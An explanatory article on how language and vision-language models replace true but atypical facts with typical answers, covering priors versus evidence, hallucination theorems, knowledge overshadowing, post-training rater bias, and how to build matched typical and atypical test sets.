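# When AI models replace true but unusual facts with typical ones

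## What it means to replace an unusual fact with a typical one

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, and many also learn from images. Much of what they learn is what is usually true, such as that people have two kidneys, that hands have five fingers, and that a man called Giovanni probably speaks Italian. These patterns lead to correct answers most of the time, but a model gets an unusual case wrong when it gives the typical answer anyway.

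One such case is horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends into a single organ. It occurs in roughly one person in 500 and can be seen on a scan. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on scans of fused kidneys as part of a benchmark of unusual anatomy. In 96% of cases the models described two separate kidneys, which would have been correct for almost any other patient. They made the same kind of error with images of hands that had six or more fingers, answering "five" in 74% of cases.

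### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. It adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the step. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, a long phase of predicting the next word in existing text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so pretraining teaches a model how text tends to continue, and teaches it facts only to the extent that they affect how text continues.

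*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) gives some of these probabilities for BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank in a sentence. For the birthplace of the Baroque composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, followed by Naples (15%), Milan (9%) and Bologna (8%). Conti came from Florence. For the place where the French composer Adolphe Adam died, BERT gave Paris about 61% and the runner-up, London, about 3%. The list for Conti looks like one that anyone could write after seeing only his name, since it consists of large Italian cities with none far ahead of the others.

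A model's *prior* for an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer before taking into account the evidence in the case. Evidence is anything in the case that bears on the answer, such as a scan, a sentence in the user's prompt or a document from a search. We can estimate a prior by asking the model the question without the evidence. For example, if we ask "How many kidneys does this patient have?" without providing a scan, the model should answer "two".

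*Overwriting* is giving the typical answer when the true answer is atypical and was available from training, the prompt, an image or a source. If a model answers "two kidneys" for a patient whose kidneys are fused into one, that is overwriting if the model received the patient's scan, but a sensible guess that happened to be wrong if it didn't. A fact is available if the system received or learned it, regardless of what its internal computation then did with it. A fused kidney that a medical student can see in the scan therefore counts as available even if the model's image-processing stage blurred it away.

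### Atypical facts and long-tail facts

An *atypical fact* is a true fact that departs from what is usual for its kind. A *long-tail fact* is one that appears seldom in training text, whether or not there is anything odd about it. (The name comes from the shape of the frequency curve, in which a few facts appear very often and most trail off into a long tail of rare ones.) The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations:

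| | Typical for its kind | Atypical for its kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in text** | Emmanuel Macron's native language is French | Barack Obama's birthplace is Honolulu |
| **Rare in text** | The actor Jean Marais's native language was French | The actor Daniel Ceccaldi's native language was French |

Obama's birthplace, Hawaii, is atypical because every other US president was born on the mainland, but the fact is not rare, since a huge amount of text states it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Obama as an example of a famous subject that a model can get wrong, because his name appears beside "Chicago" in so much text that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace.

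The two actors come from *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019). Asked for their native languages, BERT gave French for Jean Marais and Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French speaker with an Italian-sounding surname. The first answer is correct, but "Jean" alone would suggest French. To measure the effect of such hints, Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they also asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name suggests, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. BERT's share of correct first answers fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The share for a variant that received a separate code for each person or thing, in place of the letters of its name, fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. BERT is long obsolete, but when a test asks about an obscure person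 or thing for which the typical answer is true, a right answer may still be only a good guess.

Much of the research measures rarity. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve based on model size and how often the topic appears in training data. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. This is solid evidence that rare topics are harder to recall and that larger models recall more of them, but the study does not separate atypical facts from typical ones, so it provides no evidence about atypical facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that the field has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and it treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient. Obama's birthplace would therefore not count as long-tail knowledge, because it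 is mentioned so often.

How much could a study of rarity miss? Cheang and colleagues sorted questions into three groups by how many Wikipedia page views their subject gets, and put them to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They then split its wrong answers by whether the answer depended strongly on the subject's name, which they tested by cutting the internal connection from the name to the answer. Wrong answers with no strong tie to the name made up 94% of all responses for the least-viewed subjects and 34% for the most-viewed. Wrong answers that did lean on the name went the other way, from 1% to 14%. So errors of the "Chicago" type cluster on famous subjects, exactly where someone worried about the long tail would look last. (A strong association is not always the typical answer for the subject's kind, so the 14% is a rough guide to overwriting and no more.)

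The two properties do occur together in practice, which makes them easy to confuse. In tests of ChatGPT, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the true answer. When the true answer is rare and the wrong one is familiar, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had it but gave the familiar answer.

### Weighing the prior against the evidence

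Bayes' rule says how far evidence ought to move a prior. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models give in too easily to users, sets out the parts: the prior, the *likelihood* (how probable the evidence would be if a given answer were true) and the *posterior* (the probability of the answer once the evidence is in). With two competing answers the rule is easiest to use as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

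The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other.

Take a photograph of a hand and the question whether it has six fingers or five. The numbers here are illustrative. Let the prior odds of six against five be 1 to 1,000, which is in the region of the real frequency, since Mayer and colleagues put extra digits at one birth in 800 to 2,700. Suppose the photograph is blurred, and an image like it is 100 times more probable if the hand has six fingers. Then

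(1 : 1,000) × (100 : 1) = 100 : 1,000 = 1 : 10

and "five" is still ahead by 10 to 1. A model that answers "five" will be wrong if this hand has six fingers, but over many photographs as blurred as this one it will be right about ten times in eleven. Now suppose the photograph is sharp, with six separate fingers in plain view, and favours six by 100,000 to 1. Then

(1 : 1,000) × (100,000 : 1) = 100 : 1

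and "six" is ahead by 100 to 1. The prior is the same in both cases. The answer should change because the evidence did, and the crossover comes where the likelihood ratio reaches 1,000, just enough to cancel the prior.

A strong prior is therefore no fault in itself. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) makes the same point about facts that are missing from the training data. There a good model should make an educated guess, for instance by using the Italian sound of "Enrico Fermi" to arrive at Rome. The fault lies in giving clear evidence too little weight. One can write this by taking logarithms and putting a weight on each part:

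log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where both weights equal 1. If *b* drops to one half for the sharp photograph, evidence of 100,000 to 1 has the effect of evidence of about 316 to 1. "Five" is again the more probable answer, by roughly 3 to 1, despite the very clear picture.

Tasks whose input fully determines the answer make it easy to check whether real models behave this way, because the prior should play no role in them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the decoded text was a probable English word sequence and 13% when it was an improbable one. In another example, GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in ordinary text. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

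Recent models replace unusual facts with typical ones when they count things in images. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one edited to change a single count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edited pictures were clear enough to count from. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual count for the animal or object, whereas poor counting would have spread the errors over many numbers.

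I would be a mistake to conclude that these systems cannot do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on an invented classification problem with eight protein types. In the simpler version, the prompt stated the prior and the probability distributions behind the measurements, and the models had to work out the likelihoods from these. Without thinking (text a model generates to work through a question before answering), the models' answers were far from the correct posterior. With thinking, recent models computed it almost exactly. But a photograph doesn't come with stated distributions, and when Alzahrani and colleagues turned thinking on for four of their models, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by only 3.8 points.

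It is less certain where the evidence loses its weight. Alzahrani and colleagues raised open models' accuracy by 3.3 points by making them attend more strongly to the parts they had to count, without adding any new information. The models had evidently taken in some usable evidence and not used it, though a gain of that size leaves most of the gap unexplained. Mayer and colleagues suspect that part of the problem arises earlier, because typical and atypical scans look much alike in the models' internal encoding of images. Evidence weakened at that stage would lead to the same wrong answer.

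### Where the true fact lies

The true fact may be in the model's parameters, in the user's prompt or image, or in an outside source, and each case requires a different test and a different fix.

A model stores whatever it retains from its training text in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Any large model has Obama's birthplace stored this way. Asking for a fact in several wordings, including one close to the training text, tests whether the model has stored it. If any wording produces the fact, the fix is to make it easier to retrieve. Otherwise, the model probably needs further training or a document that contains the fact.

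The image shows the fused kidney, so testing what the model has learned about kidneys doesn't explain the error, and teaching it more about horseshoe kidneys may not help. The useful test is to change that fact in the input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes to match. A fix has to make the model use the information already in its input.

An outside source, such as a patient's record or an encyclopedia, helps only if the model receives it. Retrieval finds documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's prompt. A test has to check both whether the search found the right document and whether the answer agrees with it. Better search fixes the first problem but can't make the answer agree with the document, because the model can ignore a retrieved document just as it can ignore anything else in the prompt.

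The location also affects which way a model errs. Models tend to follow their prior over what an image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports about 2% accuracy for five models counting the legs of animals given an extra leg. Models often accept written statements, however, even false ones. *The Culture Within* (2026) added cultural norms to prompts where the norms opposed the model's default response. Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, adopted the stated norm in about 85% of cases when it was true and in 74% to 77% when it was false.

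In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) directly measured *a*, the weight on the prior in the formula above. They recorded the probability each model assigned to various answers to an arithmetic problem, then showed it an answer from a user or a tool. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. On the arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, so these models gave up their own answers too readily.

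The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show that any single model trusts evidence too little in some cases and too much in others. But they show why making models trust the evidence more is not a safe general fix. It would correct a model that counts five fingers in a sharp photograph of a six-fingered hand, but it would worsen the errors of a model that accepts 137 from a faulty calculator.

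## Why the typical answer wins inside a model

### What pretraining rewards

The tendency towards typical answers starts with how pretraining scores a model's predictions. For each word in the training text, the training program computes a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. The penalty is about 0.05 if the model gave the word a probability of 95%, and about 3 if it gave 5%. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average penalty.

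Suppose that 95% of the men called Giovanni in the training text speak Italian (an invented figure), and that the model has only the name to go on. If it gives Italian a probability of 95%, its average penalty is 0.20. The average rises to 0.69 if it splits its probability evenly between Italian and everything else, and to 0.24 if it gives Italian 99%, because each exception then brings a larger penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability equals the real frequency, so good prediction requires this match, which is called *calibration*.

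A model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities will answer "Italian" for 95% of the Giovannis who speak something else. With the randomness turned off, it always gives the most likely answer and gets all of these exceptions wrong, but its error rate over all Giovannis falls from 9.5% to 5%. The change would therefore look like an improvement to anyone who tracked only overall accuracy.

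None of this explains why a model would miss a fact that its training text states. If that text says that a particular Giovanni speaks Slovene, the model should get his language right. So we need to separate facts that were missing from the training text from those that were in it but that the model failed to use.

### Facts the model never saw

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must generate falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. No rule lets a reader work these out from other facts. The proof needs four assumptions:

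1. Each training document contains at most one such fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
2. Every statement in the training data is true.
3. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. (For any lunch there are many meals the person didn't eat.)
4. Once training is over, all the statements the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true, so no pattern helps it guess.

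The model then generates text without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99%,

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Take a million documents, of which 200,000 contain a fact that no other document repeats, and a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would generate falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

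Facts seen exactly once set the rate because of an old result in statistics, the Good-Turing estimate. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training data estimates how much of future text will consist of facts absent from that data. A calibrated model has to assign that much probability to statements it wasn't trained on. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model has no basis for picking out the true ones, so nearly everything it generates from this share of probability is false.

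The falsehoods in the theorem's proof are about facts the model never saw. Facts seen once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are, so the theorem doesn't mean that models get wrong what they saw only once. A model could remember all its training facts and still be subject to the bound.

This limits how much the theorem can explain about overwriting, which requires that the true fact was available. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times in training, such as the titles of published articles, or on facts that follow from rules, such as sums. They also find no statistical reason for errors that a check against a supplied document would expose. Reporting two kidneys when a scan shows one fused organ would be an error of this last kind.

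The fourth assumption matters most here, because typical answers exist only where it fails. Kalai and Vempala discuss "predictable eaters", people who eat the same lunch every day, and expect a model that has learned such habits to generate fewer falsehoods. That is right on average, but on the day a predictable eater orders something else, the model will be wrong because it has learned to give the usual lunch a high probability.

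"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, extends the theorem to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". The proof relates generating answers to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and a statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate on this task, less small corrections and a term for miscalibration. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the person to the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

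OpenAI gives an example of such an error from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, which was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The guesses vary because birthdays have no typical value, whereas wrong answers about fused kidneys nearly all give the same number. If a model gives scattered answers to a repeated question, it probably lacks the fact and has no strong pattern to fall back on.

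The theorem also doesn't make falsehoods unavoidable in finished products. It applies to *base models*, which are models that have only been pretrained, because the cross-entropy penalty pushes them towards calibration. If raising the probability of all the more likely statements by some common factor would lower the penalty, training tends to raise it until no such adjustment helps. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but, as the theorem implies, it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

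### Common statements that overshadow rarer ones

The theorem does not explain the more puzzling errors, which concern facts that the training text does contain. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute many of these errors to *overshadowing*, in which a more frequent association suppresses a less frequent one that shares most of its wording. In their opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". The country's name influenced the answer far more than the word "singer" did.

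To study this in a controlled setting, they built training data from two sets of statements. Every statement consists of some shared words, some distinguishing words and an answer. One group, for instance, has six statements, each containing the same question about where an event took place. Five of them describe different events and have the answer "Dubai". The sixth describes another event and has the answer "Istanbul". Overshadowing has occurred if the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the sixth event.

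They describe each such pair of sets with two numbers. The relative popularity is

*P* = *m* / *n*

where *m* is the number of statements with the more frequent answer and *n* the number with the less frequent one. For Dubai and Istanbul it is 5. The relative length is

*L* = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) / length of the distinguishing words

counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token and the shared words are six, so *L* = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. A high *L* means that a small part of the prompt has to change the answer.

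The outcome is the relative hallucination rate,

*R* = HR / RR

The recall rate (RR) is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is right. The hallucination rate (HR) is how often it gives the same answer when the rarer one is right. If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, then *R* = HR/RR = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. HR alone is close to a bias rate, since it counts only errors toward the common answer. Dividing by RR corrects for models that never learned the common answer properly.

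For the main experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues made statements out of randomly chosen tokens. This gave them exact counts, which real text does not allow, because the same fact can appear in countless wordings. They varied *P* from 2 to 100 and *L* from 1 to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They varied one factor at a time, holding *P* and *L* at 5 when these were not the factor under study. The results fitted a log-linear law:

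*R* = α log(*P* / *P*c)

Here α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data, and formulas of the same form hold for *L* and for the model's size *S*. Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*. Going from 2 common statements per rare one to 4 raises *R* as much as going from 50 to 100, so the first few repetitions raise it the most. The law can hold only over a limited range, because it gives a negative rate when *P* is below *P*c and a rate above 100% when *P* is large enough.

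They then used the curves from the random tokens to predict how models would behave after further training on ordinary sentences. The sentences covered invented facts about times, places and genders, along with tasks in negation, logic and arithmetic. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be four points if the observed rate was 50%. This is good evidence that the effects of popularity and length are not limited to random tokens, although the sentences followed the same design as the random data, with near-copies set against an exception.

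Zhang, Li and colleagues distinguish overshadowing from the problem of the long tail. They argue that a model can get even a common fact wrong if the competing statement is common enough by comparison. That would fit the confusion of Obama's birthplace with Chicago. Their experiments only partly support this. In the examples they spell out, the less frequent side has one statement and the more frequent side has two or five, so the experiments show what happens as the more frequent side grows. They leave open whether 10,000 statements against 1,000 behave like 10 against 1, which is the question that matters for well-known exceptions.

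The evidence from models with ordinary pretraining is thinner. OLMo is an open model released with its training text, so the researchers could count mentions in that text. When they asked OLMo for people who met two conditions, it often named people who met only one. Asked for Black scientists, it named a white scientist and an Asian scientist. The counts for the two competing groups were 120,650 and 15,204. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The counts for that query were 431 and 0. But the answer also included Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI scientist who is a woman, so the counting must have missed some mentions. These examples illustrate the effect, but the test had only five such queries, which is too few to measure it.

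One case with GPT-4o is more telling because only the length of the question changes. When asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly put the chance of finding it alive at 0%. When the question also listed the rest of the apparatus, making it look more like the famous thought experiment, the model answered 50%. The longer question still included the word "dead", but as a smaller part of a very familiar text. A single pair of prompts proves little, but anyone can repeat this test on a current model.

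The most surprising part of the law is that *R* rises with the size of the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, and that compression merges the exception into the rule. If they are right, developers could not expect the problem to shrink as models grow. There are several reasons to doubt that the experiment supports this conclusion.

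The training sets were tiny, at 19.6 million tokens according to the main text and 1.96 million according to a table. Even with the larger figure, the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 600 parameters per token. In ordinary pretraining, tokens far outnumber parameters. Dolma, OLMo's training collection, has three trillion tokens, or over 400 for each parameter of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. A model with hundreds of parameters per token has room to store every statement separately, so lack of room can't have caused the errors in these runs. But for the same reason, the runs can't show the main advantage of a larger model in ordinary pretraining, which is that it stores more of the rare facts.

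It is also unclear whether size was the only thing that changed. The models came from five families, which differ in design as well as size. The main text describes training them from scratch, but the appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on the synthetic data, which would build on whatever each model had already learned. Finally, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 has about 50 times as many. If the line continued that far, *R* would rise by nearly as much again as it did between the smallest and largest models in the experiment. Until someone tests that prediction, I would treat the effect of size as open, and the effects of popularity and length as well supported in controlled training.

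To explain overshadowing, Zhang, Li and colleagues offer a mathematical bound on a model's error for new examples of the *popular* pattern. The bound tightens as the number of popular statements and the relative length grow, and *R* rises under the same conditions. This suggests that the better a model generalises "Dubai" to new events, the more often it will apply "Dubai" to the wrong event. But the bound covers only errors on the popular statements, so it doesn't give an error rate for the rarer ones. The log-linear law is an observed regularity that the researchers have not derived from theory.

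### Where the prior acts on an answer

Overshadowing experiments examine a model's training data and its answers. They don't show whether the model still has the information it needs when it answers. Tasks solvable from the prompt alone are useful for studying this, because we know the prompt contained the necessary information.

The idea goes back to *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, as GPT-4 then did on ciphers. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, including McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, later studied what happens inside Llama 3 8B in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025).

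The model had to count a row of identical letters, decode a cipher that shifts each letter by one place, and form a word from the first letters of other words, so that "Counter Affairs Trigram" gives "CAT". It did better on all three tasks when the right answer was common in ordinary text. On the counting task, it reached high accuracy for common numbers such as multiples of ten and 0% for most others.

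A cipher example shows that the error can enter at the last step, after the model has decoded every letter correctly. The coded word was "jogjefm", which decodes to "infidel". Llama 3 wrote out the correct letters one by one (i, n, f, i, d, e, l), but then gave the decoded word as "infield", a more familiar word. The correct word begins with the token "inf", but the model produced the more common token "in", followed by "field".

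The researchers used the *logit lens* to find where in the model the prior acts. Llama 3 processes text in 32 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns this list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the lists from earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

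The researchers measured the prior for the cipher by giving the model a prompt much like the real one but asking it to guess the answer before it had seen any coded text. They recorded its scores for the first tokens of thousands of seven-letter words. They then gave it the real cipher questions, used the logit lens to read each layer's scores, and checked how closely each layer's ranking of the words matched the prior's.

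In most layers, the ranking correlated significantly with the prior on either all the questions or none of them. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that the prior acts only at certain levels of the network. The correlation is fairly weak evidence for this, since it shows where the scores resemble the prior but not that those layers cause the wrong answers. Two attempts to remove the prior directly did badly. One pushed the model along an internal direction that earlier research had linked to following the prompt over the prior, and accuracy fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. The other removed a direction linked to how common each token is, which raised accuracy on counting to 19.8% but left acronyms at 6.7%.

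Two simpler interventions worked much better. The first added the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, or a slightly longer version for the cipher task. The second was fine-tuning, a short round of further training, here on 2,000 to 8,000 examples of the task. The researchers kept every answer in the test set out of the training set, so a model that correctly counted 43 letters in the test had never seen 43 as an answer during fine-tuning.

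| Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| After fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence is the stronger evidence about the cause. It doesn't explain how to count or form an acronym, so the model must already have been able to do much better. At least in these two tasks, a good share of the errors were cases of overwriting. The sentence improved the cipher score by only 2.6 points, so the same conclusion doesn't follow for that task.

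Fine-tuning produced larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. Keeping the answers separate rules out memorised answers, but thousands of examples may still have taught the model a better method. The researchers checked this with two tasks in which the prior should matter little: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Fine-tuning helped there too, though much less, so some of the improvement is ordinary learning and the rest is consistent with the removal of the prior. The remaining counting errors also changed, with the peaks at multiples of ten disappearing and accuracy falling as the rows got longer, as one would expect if the model were really counting.

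A third method failed. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small extra network, to read the right answer from the model's internal numbers. The probe did well when test answers also occurred in its training set but fell to about 0% when they didn't, because it had learned the answers itself. A probe meant to show that a model "knows" a fact should therefore be tested on answers outside the probe's training set.

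Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and writing out more steps can help models with such tasks. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But the "infidel" example shows that writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to copy its result into the answer.

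### What later training adds

Before releasing a base model to the public, developers usually put it through *post-training*, in which it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Kalai and his co-authors argue that models keep guessing because of how they are usually graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its best guess earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so abstaining never scores better on average. The OpenAI paper reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

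When a model lacks good evidence, the guess most likely to earn points is the typical answer. A model that always answers "two kidneys" without using the scans would get full marks on a test made up of ordinary scans. If developers select or train models on such scores, they reward reliance on the prior.

Kalai and his co-authors propose that each test state a confidence target *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. A guess with a 95% chance scores 0.5 on average. In general, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. They support the proposal with a proof about scoring and a survey of benchmarks, but no training runs to show how much a change of scoring would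 help. The penalty also discourages the typical answer only if the model's confidence drops when the case is unusual. A model that gives "two kidneys" a 99% probability for a scan of a fused kidney would still answer at any target below 0.99.

Human raters may add a preference of their own. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model then trains to score well on the predictions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, set out to explain why this makes models repetitive, to the point of telling the same joke about coffee again and again. (The title refers to their remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each.) They proposed that raters favour familiar text, and wrote the rating as

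reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model) + noise

The base model's probability for a text is a proxy for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters score typical text higher than it deserves.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Because the two base models gave similar results, the finding is less likely to depend on which model is used to measure typicality.

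The effect of this bonus on the trained model follows from the standard mathematics of the method:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. When two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel and only the exponent matters. If γ is 2, an answer that used to be ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. Typicality acts as a tie-breaker, and a decisive one.

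The same formula can be applied to facts as well as jokes, though *Verbalized Sampling* does not make this calculation. Suppose a base model finds a false typical answer ten times as likely as the true atypical one. If raters have no bias towards typical answers (γ = 1), the true answer overtakes the false one once its advantage in quality multiplies its odds by more than 10. With γ = 2, it has to multiply them by more than 100. The true answer can therefore still win if raters recognise the error and mark it down heavily. But if they don't know the fact, they can't give the true answer any advantage for being true, and training makes the typical answer even more dominant.

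The HelpSteer result does not show how often either case arises. Its pairs were chosen to have equal correctness ratings, so it shows only what raters do when two answers are rated equally correct. Those answers may still differ in accuracy, since a rater who doesn't know an unusual fact may mark the false answer as correct. A direct test would need pairs in which the typical answer is false and the atypical one true, rated by people with varying knowledge of the subject.

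Later work on variety points to the same stage of training, but not to every part of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers does not by itself make models more uniform. It can raise or lower variety towards the target, depending on the model and the data. Preference training is different, because even a perfect estimate of what raters want would preserve their taste for conventional answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts where every option should come up equally often. Instruction-tuned models gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts, the leading option had a log-odds advantage of more than 14, or odds of more than a million to one.

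Such extreme odds would matter for facts if post-training sharpened factual answers in the same way. A base model that gives a true but atypical answer a 20% chance will produce it about one time in five, so someone who asks repeatedly will notice the disagreement. After strong sharpening, the model would give the typical answer every time. But raters and graders can often check factual answers, unlike a free choice among equal options. OpenAI cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the raters' knowledge evidently outweighed any preference for familiar text in those cases. However, raters are more likely to recognize a popular misconception than an error about one patient's fused kidney or an obscure actor's native language.

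## Building a test from matched typical and unusual cases

A test can detect overwriting only when the typical answer is wrong and the model has clear evidence for the right one. But a model can also fail such cases because the task is too hard. A useful test therefore matches each unusual case with a typical one and compares the results.

### The procedure

Mayer and colleagues built their test of unusual anatomy from images of real patients, and their method carries over to other subjects:

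1. Choose real atypical cases, and make sure the model will receive the evidence. Mayer and colleagues took 100 such images from public medical collections and removed any markings that gave the answer away. Where a scan had many slices, they chose one that was enough to answer the question.
2. Write down the typical answer to each question before testing any model. It may be a range. Adults usually have 28 to 32 teeth, so any number in that range counts as typical.
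3. Match each atypical case with a typical one. The match for a fused kidney is a scan that shows two separate kidneys.
4. Ask the same question about both, in words that favour neither answer.
5. Give the same questions to people, under the same conditions.
6. Report accuracy on the typical cases, accuracy on the atypical cases, and the *bias rate*, which is the share of atypical cases where the model gives the typical answer.

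Two models in the anatomy test show why a test needs typical cases as well as atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, got 25.0% of the atypical images right, and MedMO-4B, a small medical model, got 26.0%. On the typical images, Gemini scored 89.9% and MedMO only 42.9%. MedMO reads both kinds of image poorly, while Gemini fails mainly on unusual anatomy, and when it does, it nearly always gives the answer that would fit an ordinary patient.

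| | Accuracy, typical images | Accuracy, atypical images | Bias rate | Typical answers as a share of errors on atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% | 95% |
| MedMO-4B (2026) | 42.9% | 26.0% | 45.1% | 61% |
| Lingshu-7B (2025) | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% | 40% |

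A program that ignored every image and gave the typical answer would score 100% on the typical half and 0% on the atypical half, with a bias rate of 100%. If a model made mistakes only because the questions were hard, its accuracy would be similar on both halves and its errors would be spread over many answers.

The bias rate can mislead too. Lingshu-7B, another medical model, has the lowest bias rate of all the models tested, but only because it gave so many other wrong answers. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the bias rate by the share of atypical images the model got wrong. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 300 pairs of generated images, reports the same ratio under the name "commonsense collapse rate".

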